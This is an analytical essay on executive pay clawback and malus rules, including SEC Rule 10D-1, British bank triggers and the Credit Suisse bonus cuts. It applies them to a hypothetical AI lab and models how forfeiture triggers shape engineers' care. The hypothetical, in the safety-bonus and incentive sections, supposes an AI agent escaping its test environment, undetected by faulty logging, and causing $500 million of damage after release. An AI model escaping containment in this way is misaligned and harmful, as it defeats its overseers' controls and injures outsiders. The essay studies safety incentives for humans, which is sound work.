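The case for the rule is that the money belongs to the company, not the executive. In 2010 the Senate Banking Committee thought it unfair to shareholders for executives to keep pay they had received by mistake, and it did not want shareholders to need expensive lawsuits to recover it. The SEC likewise described the aim as returning money that belonged to the company and its shareholders, "not to punish wrongdoing." On that view, the head of research has no better claim to the $0.3 million than an employee accidentally paid twice has to the second payment.

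The SEC also had a practical reason for not requiring fault. Connecting each officer to the error would take time and lead to litigation, at the shareholders' expense. The Silicon Valley Bank litigation shows how long this process can take.

The SEC also expected the rule to make officers more careful about their companies' accounts, and it cited studies that found less frequent restatements after companies adopted clawbacks. But it treated this greater care as an additional benefit. The argument from ownership would justify recovery even if it didn't change how executives behaved.

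Repaying the excess is a rather weak deterrent to deliberate fraud. Suppose an executive could gain $300,000 by falsifying the accounts, and the chance of a restatement within the recovery period was 20%. If repayment were the only consequence, the executive would still gain $240,000 on average (80% of $300,000), ignoring tax. Deterrence therefore also depends on the threat of prosecution and dismissal.

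### Objections to the rule

Several commenters wanted the SEC to limit recovery to officers who had a role in the error or in financial reporting. Their objection has some force if recovery is meant to improve the accounts, because a head of research can do little about how the finance department records subscriptions. It is much weaker against the argument from ownership, because officers don't deserve the excess pay any more for having had no influence over the error.

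The SEC did accept a narrower fairness objection. Its original proposal would have made companies recover some pay that people had received before they became executive officers. Some commenters said this would discourage employees from accepting promotion, and the final rule exempts that pay.

Trotter, a partner at the law firm Latham & Watkins, argues that the rule is unlawful because it goes further than the statute. Section 954 requires recovery only after a restatement "due to the material noncompliance of the issuer" with a reporting requirement. In a little r case, he says, the company has never published a material error, because the earlier accounts were not materially wrong and the company corrects the accumulated error before it can make the current accounts materially wrong.

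The SEC answers that accounting standards define any revision that corrects an error in published accounts as a restatement. It also argues that the error would have been material if the company had left it uncorrected or corrected all of it in the current year. Trotter replies that companies need not apply those standards to immaterial items. He adds that a senior SEC official said in 2015 that the original proposal covered only Big R restatements.

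Trotter's second point concerns the principal accounting officer or controller, whom the rule always covers. The statute mentions only executive officers, and a controller is not necessarily one under the general definition in securities law. Both points became more dangerous for the SEC in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

Trotter's argument about little r restatements seems the stronger of the two, because "would have been material" is a strained reading of "material noncompliance". But even if both his arguments succeeded, an innocent executive would still have to repay the excess after a Big R restatement, because the statute itself has no misconduct requirement.

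The SEC included little r restatements partly because companies have some influence over how they classify an error. It cited research finding that companies with recovery policies were more likely to report their errors as little r. Similarly, if a lab's no-fault trigger required $100 million of harm to outsiders, executives with stock at stake would have a strong reason to prefer an estimate of $95 million. Outside auditors review a company's judgment about whether an accounting error is material, and a lab would need someone equally independent to estimate the harm.

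### How often companies restate and recover

The rule can apply no more often than companies restate their financial statements. SEC staff counted 227 restatements in 2021, according to Trotter, and fewer than a quarter were Big R. Including little r restatements therefore more than quadrupled the number of potential triggers. In 2020 about 76% of restatements were little r, according to data from the research firm Audit Analytics cited in the SEC's release.

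Most of these restatements need not lead to any recovery. An error might have understated profit, in which case the officers were probably underpaid, or it might have affected a figure that their bonuses do not depend on. If a company's executives receive only salary and time-vested stock, there is nothing to recover, however large the error. Little r restatements also tend to have small effects on the share price, so the SEC expected recoveries of price-based pay after them to be small and infrequent. The counts predate the listing standards, which took effect in 2023, so they do not show how many companies have recovered pay since.

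Annual reports contain some of the information needed for such a count. A company ticks one box on the cover page if its accounts correct an earlier error, and another if the correction required it to work out whether any executive had been overpaid. It must also disclose what it did to recover any excess.

The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed on 13 November 2026, would remove both boxes. It is part of a wider effort to cut the cost of reporting on executive pay, and the public will have 60 days to comment after it appears in the Federal Register. The proposal would not amend Rule 10D-1 or change the duty to recover excess pay, and it would keep a separate item for disclosing attempts at recovery. But anyone counting how often restatements led to a pay review would have to search the reports themselves, which is slower than looking at the boxes on each cover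 page.

### A safety bonus paid by mistake

A faithful safety version of the rule would recover pay that was based on a safety measurement later found to be wrong. Suppose a lab promises each member of a release team $100,000 if its agent fails to escape from a test environment in 1,000 attempts. The log shows no escapes, so the lab pays the bonus. Six months later, an engineer discovers that the logging tool missed one type of network connection and that the agent had escaped twelve times. Nobody earned the bonus under the corrected result, so each team member repays $100,000.

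If C was on that team, C repays the bonus too, even though C warned that the environment was not secure. This seems fair enough, because C would not have received the money if the log had been accurate. E works on another product and received no bonus, so E repays nothing.

Now suppose the log was accurate. The agent failed to escape in all 1,000 attempts, but on its first day in public use it escaped through a weakness the evaluation did not cover and did $500 million of damage. The team would keep the bonus because it met the condition. Similarly, Rule 10D-1 lets executives keep bonuses based on accurate profits even if the company goes bankrupt a year later. To recover the bonus after such an accident, a lab would have to make it conditional on having no accidents as well as on the test result.

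Evaluations are harder to correct than accounts. Accountants can usually rebuild last year's revenue from contracts and invoices, but a lab can repeat an evaluation only if it has kept the same version of the model and the test environment. Otherwise, it may discover that a test was invalid but be unable to tell whether the agent would have passed a valid one. The bonus terms would need a default for such cases. Treating the test as failed gives the team a reason to check its equipment, but some employees would lose bonuses they would have earned with a valid test. Letting employees keep the money would reward poor record-keeping.

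The lab would also need a definition of "invalid". Accounting has detailed published standards on what counts as an error, and independent auditors to apply them. But an evaluation team could argue for months about whether a flawed prompt or an unrealistic environment invalidated a result or only limited the conclusions it supported. The bonus terms could reduce such disputes by listing specific defects that make a result invalid, such as missing logs or a test run on the wrong version of the model.

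### Why time-vested stock needs another justification

If the lab applied Rule 10D-1's formula to A to E after the agent's escape, it would compare what each employee was due to receive with what they would have been due if the lab had known the truth about the test environment. Their stock vests with continued service and does not depend on any test result, so both figures are $2 million. The lab would therefore recover nothing from any of the five, including A, who disabled the network block on purpose.

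The best argument for treating time-vested stock as unearned is that it was worth $2 million only because investors did not know how unsafe the lab was. An employee who sold vested shares before the accident would have profited from that ignorance, much as an executive profits from a share price inflated by false accounts. But Rule 10D-1 does not apply this reasoning even to accounting errors. An officer whose stock vests with service alone may keep the gain from selling at an inflated price. The argument also has little relevance to the unvested stock of A to E, who have not sold anything and would share in any fall in the price.

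Section 304 is a closer precedent because it covers all equity-based pay and profits from share sales, regardless of how much resulted from the false accounts. But it applies only to the two most senior executives and only after misconduct at the company, so it gives little support for taking stock from an engineer after an accident that may have involved no misconduct.

The argument from ownership also depends on who receives the money. When the head of research repays $0.3 million, the money goes back to the company that overpaid. If a lab cancels $2 million of C's stock, its remaining shareholders benefit, although most of the $500 million of damage fell on outsiders. The lab could promise an equal sum to the victims, but that would be compensation for harm C did not cause.

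A lab that takes time-vested stock after an accident is therefore imposing a penalty or making employees share a loss. It needs to show that the prospect of losing stock would prevent accidents, or that employees can fairly be made to share the losses from those that happen. It also has to choose the amount. Under Rule 10D-1, the $0.3 million is calculated from the bonus formula and the corrected accounts, but a lab has no similar way to calculate whether C should lose $20,000 or the full $2 million.

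## Cuts by rank or after a failure, without a finding of personal fault

Under a rank-based cut, a defined failure triggers the forfeiture, and the employee's seniority determines how much they lose. Nobody has to recalculate a bonus or investigate what each person did. Most precedents come from banking. Regulators wrote triggers of this kind after the 2008 crisis, and in 2023 the Swiss government imposed a rank-based cut on about 1,000 Credit Suisse managers.

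### The British malus and clawback triggers

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets minimum triggers for the variable pay of senior bankers and other staff whose work can expose a bank to serious risk. As its rulebook stood in late 2025, the triggers were these:

| Event | Malus (unvested pay) | Clawback (vested pay) | Is personal fault necessary? |
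|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour by the employee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Material error by the employee | Yes | Yes | The employee must have made the error, but the rule does not mention negligence |
| Material failure of risk management at the bank or business unit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Material downturn in the results of the bank or business unit | Yes | No | No |

For the first two events, the bank needs only "reasonable evidence", so it can act before a court or tribunal has settled the facts.

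The second trigger, material error, would make it much easier to take stock from B, who misconfigured the network block, because it doesn't depend on a standard of reasonable care. A lab with the British wording would only have to show that B made the error and that it was serious. The drawback is that a careful engineer could lose stock too, for instance by following a supplier's manual that turned out to be wrong.

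A failure of risk management is a fault of the organisation. This trigger is narrower than one based on harm alone, because somebody still has to decide that the bank's controls failed. If a lab's agent escaped through a flaw that no competent team could have found and did $500 million of damage, the damage would meet a $100 million harm trigger, but the lab might not have failed at risk management.

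PRA guidance tells banks to consider malus for the people directly to blame for such a failure, for staff who could reasonably have known of the problem and did too little about it, and for those whose role or seniority makes them indirectly responsible. Before clawing back vested pay, a bank must weigh how close the employee was to the failure and how much responsibility they had. The British rules therefore take rank into account but set no fixed percentage for it.

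A downturn triggers only malus (cuts to unvested pay), not clawback. This seems sensible, because a recession in 2027 is poor evidence that a banker did not deserve the bonus she received in 2024. While a bonus is unvested, though, the bank can treat it as a stake in its future results.

### The 2016 proposal under section 956

Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act required six US agencies to write joint rules against pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions. Their 2016 proposal covered senior executives and significant risk-takers at institutions with at least $50 billion in assets. It distinguished unpaid from paid compensation more sharply than the British rules do.

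For unvested pay, an institution would have had to consider a cut after any of these events:

- poor financial results caused by a significant departure from its own risk limits
- inappropriate risk-taking, even if it did no financial damage
- a material failure of risk management or controls
- a breach of legal or supervisory standards that led to enforcement action or a restatement

The review would have covered people directly responsible for the event and people responsible because of their position. The proposal required the power to claw back vested pay for seven years, but only from someone who had committed fraud, intentionally misrepresented information used to set their pay, or engaged in misconduct that significantly harmed the institution.

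If half of D's $2 million had vested before the agent escaped, terms modelled on the proposal would let the lab cut the unvested $1 million because D was the vice-president in charge when the lab's controls failed. The lab could cut the vested $1 million only if D had done something seriously wrong.

A rule-maker has several reasons to draw the line between malus and clawback. Clawback is expensive to enforce, so it makes most sense where the case against the person is strong. People plan their lives around pay they already have. Mistakes are also easier to correct under malus, because a lab that wrongly withholds stock can release it later, while an employee who has sold a house to repay a clawback cannot easily buy it back.

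The difference also creates an incentive to hide failures near the vesting date. An executive who discovers a control failure in February, with $1 million due to vest in March, gains by keeping quiet for a month. Concealment might count as misconduct, but the lab would have to prove it. The lab could reduce this incentive by making forfeiture depend on when the failure happened, whether or not the stock has since vested.

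The agencies never adopted the 2016 text as a final rule. The FDIC and several others proposed it again in May 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them, and the Act requires all six agencies to act together. When the FDIC withdrew its support in March 2025, Section 956 still had no final rule, almost fifteen years after Congress passed it.

### The cuts at Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse lost its customers' confidence in March 2023 and survived on public support until UBS took it over. By the end of that month, it had drawn 168 billion Swiss francs of emergency loans from the Swiss National Bank. The federal government guaranteed some of these loans and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on Credit Suisse assets.

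Article 10a of the Swiss Banking Act requires the government to take measures on pay when a systemically important bank receives federal aid. On 21 March, two days after the takeover was announced, the finance ministry froze the bank's outstanding variable pay. Its final order of 23 May set the cuts by rank. The order's text appears in the German-language judgment of the Federal Administrative Court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Urteil vom 31. März 2025* (2025):

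| Level | Cut in outstanding variable pay |
|---|---|
| Executive board | 100% |
| One level below | 50% |
| Two levels below | 25% |

The order covered awards that the bank had promised by the end of 2022 but not yet paid, and some awards from 2023. All the cuts were malus. For pay that executive board members had already received since 2019, the ministry only told the bank to examine whether it could legally recover the money.

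Just over 1,000 people lost a total of 62 million francs, according to the Federal Department of Finance's *Federal Council measures concerning variable remuneration at Credit Suisse/UBS* (2024). That was about a tenth of the 635 million francs of deferred variable pay that all Credit Suisse employees still held. The collapse of the bank's share price had cost them far more, as the same awards had been worth 2.76 billion francs when granted.

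The ministry stopped at three levels because it thought responsibility lay at the top and feared that wider cuts would drive good people out while UBS was trying to stabilise the business. The board of directors lost nothing because its members received a fixed fee and had no variable pay to cut. A lab that applied a rank-based cut only to stock would have the same gap if some of its leaders took their pay in cash.

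Employees lost another 356 million francs because the bank had paid part of their bonuses in awards linked to its AT1 bonds, a type of debt that can be written down to zero in a crisis. When the Swiss financial regulator, Finma, ordered the write-down, the awards became worthless too, whatever their holders' rank. These losses were almost six times as large as the rank-based cut. AWP's *UBS gewinnt laut Bloomberg US-Rechtsstreit um Boni für CS-Manager* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a New York court confirmed an arbitration ruling against two former managers who had contested the loss, and that other US claims were still pending.

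### Why the Federal Administrative Court annulled the order

Fifteen managers appealed, and three later withdrew. None of the remaining twelve had been on the executive board, so each had lost half or a quarter of their outstanding awards, ranging from several thousand to several hundred thousand francs.

The court treated the awards as property because the bank had made binding promises under employment contracts, and the Swiss constitution protects such contractual claims. Given the sums involved, the court held that the government needed clear and explicit statutory authority to cancel the awards.

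The court could not find that authority in Article 10a, which lets the government order pay measures "for the duration of" the aid. It read these words as a limit on how long a measure could last, so the government could stop the bank from paying bonuses while the bank depended on public support, but could not cancel them permanently. All the aid had ended by 11 August 2023. The government's explanatory report on the law had mentioned measures going as far as cancellation, but the court said the report could not supply a legal basis that the statute lacked. Because it found no legal basis, the court did not consider whether the cuts were proportionate.

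The ministry and UBS had also argued that the managers deserved the cuts because they shared responsibility for the bank's failure. According to the judgment, Article 10a does not require the affected employees to be responsible for the bank's need for aid, and the Bundesverwaltungsgericht noted that neither side disputed that this question was legally irrelevant. *Bonus battles* (Deillon, 2025), a law-firm summary, reports nearly the opposite. It lists "insufficient causality" among the grounds of the decision and states that measures must rest on identifiable misconduct or breach of duty.

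The Federal Administrative Court added that the accusation was unproven. The ministry had not investigated any of the twelve managers or given them a hearing, and nobody had shown that any of them caused excessive risks. The court's English summary, *No bonus reductions for former CS Managers* (2025), puts this under the heading "Responsibility is not the issue". The managers won because of the statute's wording, and would have won even if some of them had been to blame.

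The ministry had weakened its own position by saying that it did not have to prove individual responsibility, while justifying the three tiers on the ground that senior managers were responsible. A lab could easily make the same mistake. Vice-presidents who lose stock because of their rank have little to dispute beyond the event and the rank itself, but they will ask for evidence if the lab says they were to blame.

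### Why the Federal Supreme Court restored it

The Federal Department of Finance appealed, saying in *Variable remuneration at Credit Suisse* (2025) that the lower court had ignored exceptional circumstances the legislature could not have foreseen. On 16 September 2026 the Federal Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision, and the ruling is final.

The higher court disagreed, holding that "for the duration of" the aid describes the period in which the government may order measures, so a measure ordered within that period can be permanent. As cash.ch reported, the court found support in another paragraph of Article 10a, which says that the legal claim to variable pay "can be limited". Limiting a claim suggests more than postponing payment. The court also gave weight to the explanatory report that the lower court had set aside. The power extended to bonuses from earlier years, because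 managers had earned them while the bank's need for rescue was developing.

The managers argued that the cuts punished them. The Supreme Court answered that Article 10a is preventive, and that the managers had been warned in their pay plans that the bonuses could be cancelled. It added that if the bank merely paid the bonuses later, the managers would still benefit indirectly from the aid, "with a time lag", which would create "perverse incentives", according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*.

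On proportionality, the court pointed to the graduated percentages and the modest size of the losses. The average cut was 68,000 francs, or about 5% of the average cash pay of about 1.4 million that the managers kept from their last year of employment. cash.ch does not specify whether these averages cover the twelve managers or everyone affected, but the ministry's total of 62 million francs also works out at roughly 60,000 per person.

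### How much the warnings in the pay plans mattered

Swiss law requires systemically important banks to reserve the right to limit variable pay if they receive state aid. Credit Suisse's plans therefore had a "Government Support" clause, which allowed the bank to "fully or partially cancel any award already granted" after 1 January 2012 that had not yet vested. UBS argued that the managers had accepted this clause year after year.

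The clause did not justify the cuts in the lower court. Both sides accepted that the bank could use it only if the government had made a valid order under Article 10a, and the court found the order unlawful. The Supreme Court held that the order was valid and that the clause showed the managers had had fair notice.

Without a statute, a lab would have only the contract to rely on, and the Credit Suisse wording would be a poor model. It named the event but gave no levels or percentages and left the bank "full discretion". A manager could know that a rescue might reduce her deferred pay, but she could not guess that she would lose 25% rather than all of it. A lab could state the levels and percentages in the award agreement.

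The case also shows that an employer can gain from cutting deferred pay. In March 2023 Credit Suisse asked the ministry not to block the bonuses. After the takeover, UBS defended the order in court, and the judges observed that UBS gained to the extent that the managers lost. A lab that decides whether its own employees forfeit pay has the same conflict of interest, which is a reason to fix the percentages in advance.

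### Limits of the Swiss precedent

Article 10a applies only when a systemically important bank receives federal aid, and the Supreme Court's reasoning relies on that aid throughout. The public had an interest in preventing "unreasonably high variable compensation" because taxpayers were supporting the bank. An AI lab that pays for an accident out of its own funds is not using public money to reward its staff. The precedent would fit better if a government had to rescue a lab, or had to compensate the victims because the lab could not.

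The size of the cut also matters. The court could readily call a cut of about 5% of annual cash pay reasonable. Stock makes up a much larger share of pay at AI labs. If D earns $500,000 a year in cash, a cut on the Credit Suisse scale would be about $25,000. Losing all $2 million of unvested stock would cost D the equivalent of four years of cash pay, and the reported reasoning doesn't suggest that the court would have accepted that as readily.

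The ruling also concerns bonuses at a company that had failed as a whole, so it offers less support for cutting every senior employee's pay after an accident in one team at an otherwise healthy company. It is based on a Swiss statute and does not bind California courts.

Switzerland is planning to add a fault-based trigger. The government has proposed rules defining senior bankers' duties of care and supervision, and LawInside reports that they would let a bank cut variable pay for a breach. The existing power would still cover managers who had breached no duty but whose bank needed a rescue.

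### A voluntary cut at Qantas

In mid-2025, hackers accessed the personal data of about 5.7 million customers of Qantas, the Australian airline, through an outside platform used by one of its call centres. In September the board cut the annual bonuses of the chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, and five other executives by 15 percentage points, though no law or regulator required it to. Hudson lost A$250,000, and the six together lost about A$800,000.

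The board said it made the cut because of the effect on customers and that the cut reflected the executives' "shared accountability". It did not accuse any of them of causing the breach. Hudson lost around 4%, close to the average at Credit Suisse, and still received about A$6.3 million in total pay that year.

All six lost the same number of percentage points, so the cut depended on membership of the executive team, not on rank within it. The board made the cut before it awarded the bonuses, when nobody yet had a contractual claim to the money, so Qantas avoided the kind of property dispute over which Credit Suisse's managers went to court. A lab could likewise reduce its next round of stock grants before awarding them. But the Qantas board chose the size of the cut after the data breach, so the executives could not have known beforehand how much they would lose. Reducing a future grant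 also has no effect on someone who leaves before the next round.

### What A to E would lose

Suppose the lab adopts the Swiss percentages, with vice-presidents in the top tier, directors in the second and engineers in the third. D is a vice-president, and the other four are engineers. Each holds $2 million of unvested stock, and the $500 million of damage triggers the cuts.

| Who the cut covers | A | B | C | D | E |
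|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice-presidents only | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2 million | $0 |
| All three tiers in the division that ran the test | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $2 million | $0 |
| All three tiers across the company | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $2 million | $500,000 |

D loses the most in every version, even if approving the test was reasonable on the information available. A, who knowingly disabled the block, never loses more than C, who warned that the environment was not secure. If E were a director, the company-wide version would take $1 million from E, twice as much as from A, although E had never heard of the test. (Whether any of this is fair is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

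The British triggers would spread the losses differently. A's conduct is misbehaviour and B's is probably a material error, so the lab could cut their stock. It could also cut D's stock for a failure of risk management, because D is senior. C was close to the failure but reported the danger, and E was neither close to it nor responsible for it, so both would probably keep all their stock. To get this result, the lab has to investigate each person's role, which a fixed percentage cut would not require.

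A lab could also combine the two approaches. It would apply a rank-based cut to D and the other vice-presidents soon after the accident, and a fault-based trigger would let it take the rest of A's stock once an investigation had established what A did.

Tiers are harder to define at a lab than at a bank. Anthropic and OpenAI give many of their engineers and researchers the same title, "member of technical staff", whether they lead a major project or have just joined. The lab would have to base the tiers on something else, such as authority to approve a test or release a model. The cut would then be better aimed at the people who can prevent an accident, but employees might avoid taking on that authority.

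The same percentage cut can also produce very unequal losses. A vice-president who joined last year may hold $2 million of unvested stock, while a colleague of the same rank whose grant has nearly finished vesting holds $200,000. A 50% cut takes $1 million from the newcomer and $100,000 from the colleague, even if the colleague has run the division for years. The lab could narrow the gap by setting the cut as a multiple of annual salary, up to the value of the unvested stock, but without a clawback the colleague could still lose no more than $200,000.

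## Which trigger makes employees more careful: the theory

The two triggers may differ in how careful they make employees. Economists have studied a similar choice in accident law, between strict liability and negligence. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) is the classic comparison.

In Shavell's model, people weigh the cost of taking care against what they expect to pay for accidents. Under strict liability they pay for all the harm, so they take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under negligence they take the same precautions, because a careful person pays nothing. Both rules therefore produce the same care if damages equal the harm and courts judge care correctly. If an employee can lose only $2 million after a $500 million accident, damages are far smaller than the harm, and the two rules can lead to different levels of care.

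### An engineer who alone controls the risk

Let p be the chance that a test does enough harm to meet the trigger, and W the pay that the employee would then lose. Suppose one engineer is solely responsible for isolating the test environment, and her W is $2 million. p is 2% if she skips a thorough check and 1% if she does it. The check costs her $15,000 in lost evenings and a smaller bonus for finishing late.

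Under a no-fault trigger she loses W whenever harm occurs, so her expected loss is p × W, which is $40,000 without the check and $20,000 with it. The check costs her less than this $20,000 reduction, so she does it.

A fault-based trigger can give her a stronger incentive. If careless employees forfeit their stock whenever harm occurs, she still expects to lose $40,000 by skipping the check. Doing the check now reduces her expected loss by the full $40,000, to zero, because careful employees keep their stock even after an accident.

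Half of that saving comes from accidents that the check would not have prevented. If the lab must also prove but-for causation, she keeps her stock after those accidents, and the saving falls back to $20,000. Kahan's *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (1989) made this point about tort law. Ben-Shahar's *Causation and Forseeability* (2000) retells Kahan's example of a stadium owner who builds a 9-foot fence when a careful owner would have built a 10-foot one. The owner should pay for the damage if a ball clears the fence at nine and a half feet, but not if it clears it at twelve, since a 10-foot fence would not have stopped that ball. Most earlier models assumed that a careless owner paid in both cases.

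A lab may not be able to tell which accidents the check would have prevented. If it knows only that skipping the check doubled the risk, the chance that the omission caused any particular accident is exactly 50%. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so under that rule the engineer would always keep her stock. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) discusses an alternative in which people pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm. If the engineer lost half her stock after every accident that followed a skipped check, the check would again save her $20,000.

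### One engineer in a large team

Most serious accidents at a lab would depend on many people. Suppose one team member's check still costs her $15,000 but reduces p only from 2% to 1.98%. Under a no-fault trigger, she has almost no reason to do it, because it saves her an average of only $400 (0.02% of $2 million). Yet the check is well worth doing, since it prevents an average of $100,000 of harm (0.02% of $500 million). She would need more than $75 million of stock at risk before a no-fault trigger gave her enough reason to do the check.

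A fault-based trigger works much better if it doesn't require causation. A careless team member then faces a 2% chance of an accident, after which she loses $2 million if investigators discover her carelessness. If q is the chance that they discover it, the check saves her an expected $40,000 × q, so it is worth doing if q is above 37.5%.

If the lab has to prove but-for causation, the employee has almost no incentive to do the check. Her check would have prevented only one accident in a hundred, so it saves her at most $400.

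| Trigger | Saving for an engineer who alone controls the risk | Saving for one member of a large team |
|---|---|---|
| No-fault | $20,000 | $400 |
| Fault-based, without causation | $40,000 × q | $40,000 × q |
| Fault-based, with but-for causation | $20,000 × q | $400 × q |

The "alone or together with others" wording that solves this problem for A and B helps little here, because 99 accidents in 100 would have happened even if the team member had done her check. The lab would have to ask only whether her carelessness raised the risk of the kind of accident that occurred, a test Ben-Shahar calls prospective causation. This test still excludes coincidences, such as an 1899 case in which a speeding streetcar reached a spot just as a tree fell there. A slower streetcar would have missed the tree, but speeding does not make a falling tree more likely to hit a streetcar.

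All these calculations assume that the engineer knows the probabilities, cares only about her average gain or loss, and faces no other penalty, such as dismissal. They also assume that investigations cost nothing and that investigators never blame a careful engineer. If investigators wrongly blamed careful engineers after 10% of accidents, q would have to be above about 47% for the team member's check to be worthwhile.

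Her colleagues' behaviour matters too. If fifty engineers all did their checks, p would fall to 1%, and each engineer would have less to fear from skipping a check. The lab would then need a q of about 74% to keep them all careful.

Mistaken findings can also make people too careful, as Shavell shows. Suppose extra paperwork would prevent no accidents but would reduce a careful team member's chance of being wrongly blamed from 20% to 5%. The paperwork would be worth about $5,900 to her. A causation requirement would cut that to about $60, so it weakens the incentive to take useless precautions as well as useful ones.

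### Care that no investigator can see

Investigators can find out whether an engineer ran a required test, but not how hard she thought about the result. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. Courts can't observe this, so a negligence rule gives drivers no reason to do it. Strict liability does, because attentive drivers have fewer accidents to pay for. In the same way, if one engineer alone controls a risk, a no-fault trigger gives her a reason to read the logs attentively, because doing so makes her less likely to lose her deferred pay, even if nobody can check how carefully she read them.

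This is a good argument for a no-fault trigger, but it depends on how much an accident reveals about the employee. In 1979, the economist Bengt Holmström and Shavell each published a test for this, called the informativeness principle. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström 2016) states that an additional signal is valuable in setting pay if and only if it "carries additional information about what the agent did".

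For the engineer who alone controls the risk, an accident is twice as likely if she was careless (2% against 1%). The accident is therefore evidence about her care, and the lab should probably use it in setting her pay even if an investigation finds nothing. For the team member, an accident is only 1.01 times as likely if she was careless, so it is almost no evidence about her care. E works on another product, so the accident is no evidence about E's care.

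An investigation can provide much better evidence than the accident itself of whether a particular team member was careful. If investigators found fault with 60% of careless engineers and 10% of careful ones, a finding of fault would be six times as likely for a careless engineer as for a careful one.

The principle matters little if employees are indifferent to risk, as Shavell's 1980 model assumes, because they then mind a random loss no more than a fixed loss equal to its average. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) assumes an employee who dislikes risk. Such an employee wants extra pay for bearing it, so making E's stock depend on the accident would cost the lab money without making E more careful.

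Holmström's lecture also describes someone with burglary insurance who can make a break-in less likely but cannot affect how much damage it does. The policy should have a fixed deductible, because only the break-in is evidence about the person's precautions. By the same reasoning, if an engineer's care affects whether an agent escapes but not what it does afterwards, the lab should take the same amount of stock after $100 million of damage as after $500 million.

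A lab can also look for evidence of carelessness before anything goes wrong. Ben-Shahar describes proposals to make people pay for creating an unreasonable risk whether or not harm follows, although these proposals would bring many more cases to court. A lab could audit some of its engineers' checks and take stock away from those who skipped them. With $2 million at stake, an engineer would do a $15,000 check if the chance of being caught exceeded 0.75%. If audits caught one careless engineer in ten, a cut of just over $150,000 would be enough. But careful engineers would lose stock through mistaken findings even in years without an accident. Audits therefore suit plain omissions better than disputed judgments.

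### Discouraging risky activity

Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, and they do so more often if they drive more. Shavell's main criticism of the negligence rule is that drivers who take reasonable care never have to pay damages, so they have no reason to consider the harm from an extra trip. Under strict liability, they make the trip only if it is worth more to them than the damages they expect to pay.

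Suppose D can approve either five or ten tests a year, and each test has a 1% chance of causing serious harm even with every reasonable precaution. The five extra tests cost D nothing under a fault-based trigger, but under a no-fault trigger each one raises D's expected loss by up to $20,000, so D has a reason to approve only the more valuable tests.

That could make D too cautious. Strict liability can be "crushing", in Shavell's word, when it makes people pay for losses they could not have prevented, because they may abandon a useful activity. D would also have a reason to cancel tests meant to discover dangerous behaviour before customers use a model, and the harm might then occur after release, when D's stock had already vested.

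A lab can also control activity more directly than a court can. Shavell suggests that negligence law may ignore how much people drive because courts would struggle to determine how much they should drive and how much they actually do. A lab has a record of every test, so it would learn little more from an accident about how many tests D had approved. It can also limit the number or require a second approval. The activity argument is more persuasive for choices that are hard to record, such as how ambitious a product an executive proposes.

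### Giving colleagues a reason to watch each other

A no-fault trigger that covers a whole team gives its members a reason to prevent one another's mistakes. Holmström (1982) provides some theoretical support in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, which analyzes free riding, the tendency to do less when others share the benefit of your work. If ten partners divide their profits equally, a partner who works harder does all the extra work but receives only a tenth of what it earns.

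Holmström's solution is to set a target that the team can reach only if everyone does their part, and to penalise every member if the team misses it. A member who slacks then loses a full share. Someone outside the team, such as a lab's shareholders, has to keep the forfeited money, because the penalty would be weaker if the members could divide that money among themselves.

The solution is much less effective when the result depends on chance. In Holmström's basic case, the team is certain to miss its target if one member slacks. In the large-team example, a careless engineer usually goes unpunished, because a test ends without serious harm 98% of the time. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmström's result also does not generally hold for people who dislike risk.

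Free riding also weakens the incentive to watch colleagues. If C persuades one careless teammate to do a check, C's expected loss falls by the same $400. The incentive is much larger when a single mistake creates most of the danger. If C notices that the network block is off, and restoring it would reduce p from 2% to 1%, getting it restored cuts C's expected loss by $20,000 under a no-fault trigger. Under a fault-based trigger, C's deferred pay is safe once C sends a written warning, so C gains nothing by pressing the matter until someone acts.

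After an accident, however, a team-wide trigger gives everyone on the team a reason to hide it. C would benefit from showing investigators the warning under a fault-based trigger, but under a no-fault trigger the warning doesn't protect C, who loses $2 million if the lab learns what happened.

Team members may also doubt that the lab would punish all of them. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, model a manager who sees only that a project failed and does not want to punish people who weren't responsible. At most one member can be responsible for the failure, but the manager can't tell who, and so punishes nobody. The members expect this and do no work. Naming one person responsible in advance solves this only if the manager cannot blame anyone else.

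A lab could apply this by naming an owner for each test and putting only the owner's stock at risk. The owner would need enough influence to get colleagues to help, since colleagues in the model respond to such requests. If the lab preferred to penalise the whole team, it could write a fixed percentage into the award agreement so that the board could not relent afterwards.

### The limit on what an employee can lose

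Economists call people judgment-proof if they cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Shavell shows that such people tend to take too little care, because they ignore any harm beyond what they can pay for.

The engineer who alone controls the risk can prevent $5 million of expected harm (1% of $500 million) by doing her check. If she had to pay for the whole accident, she would do the check even if it cost her $4 million. With $2 million of stock at risk, she will do it only if it costs her less than $20,000 under a no-fault trigger, or less than $40,000 under a fault-based trigger that catches all carelessness and ignores causation. If the check cost $30,000, she would do it only under the fault-based trigger. Shavell finds the same advantage for negligence in general. People who meet the standard of care escape all liability, so the threat of liability can make them careful even when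 their assets are somewhat smaller than the harm.

The limit matters less than it may seem, because the lab pays for most safety measures, such as the servers for an isolated test environment. For an engineer, taking care usually means extra work, an awkward conversation or a missed bonus.

A bonus can easily outweigh either trigger, though. Suppose that when A switched off the network block to meet a deadline, p rose from 1% to 2%, and that A would have received a $50,000 bonus for finishing on time. Leaving the block on would have cost A the bonus and saved at most $40,000 in expected forfeiture. If the bonus had been $10,000, either trigger would have been strong enough to make A leave the block on, provided that investigators were likely to discover what A did.

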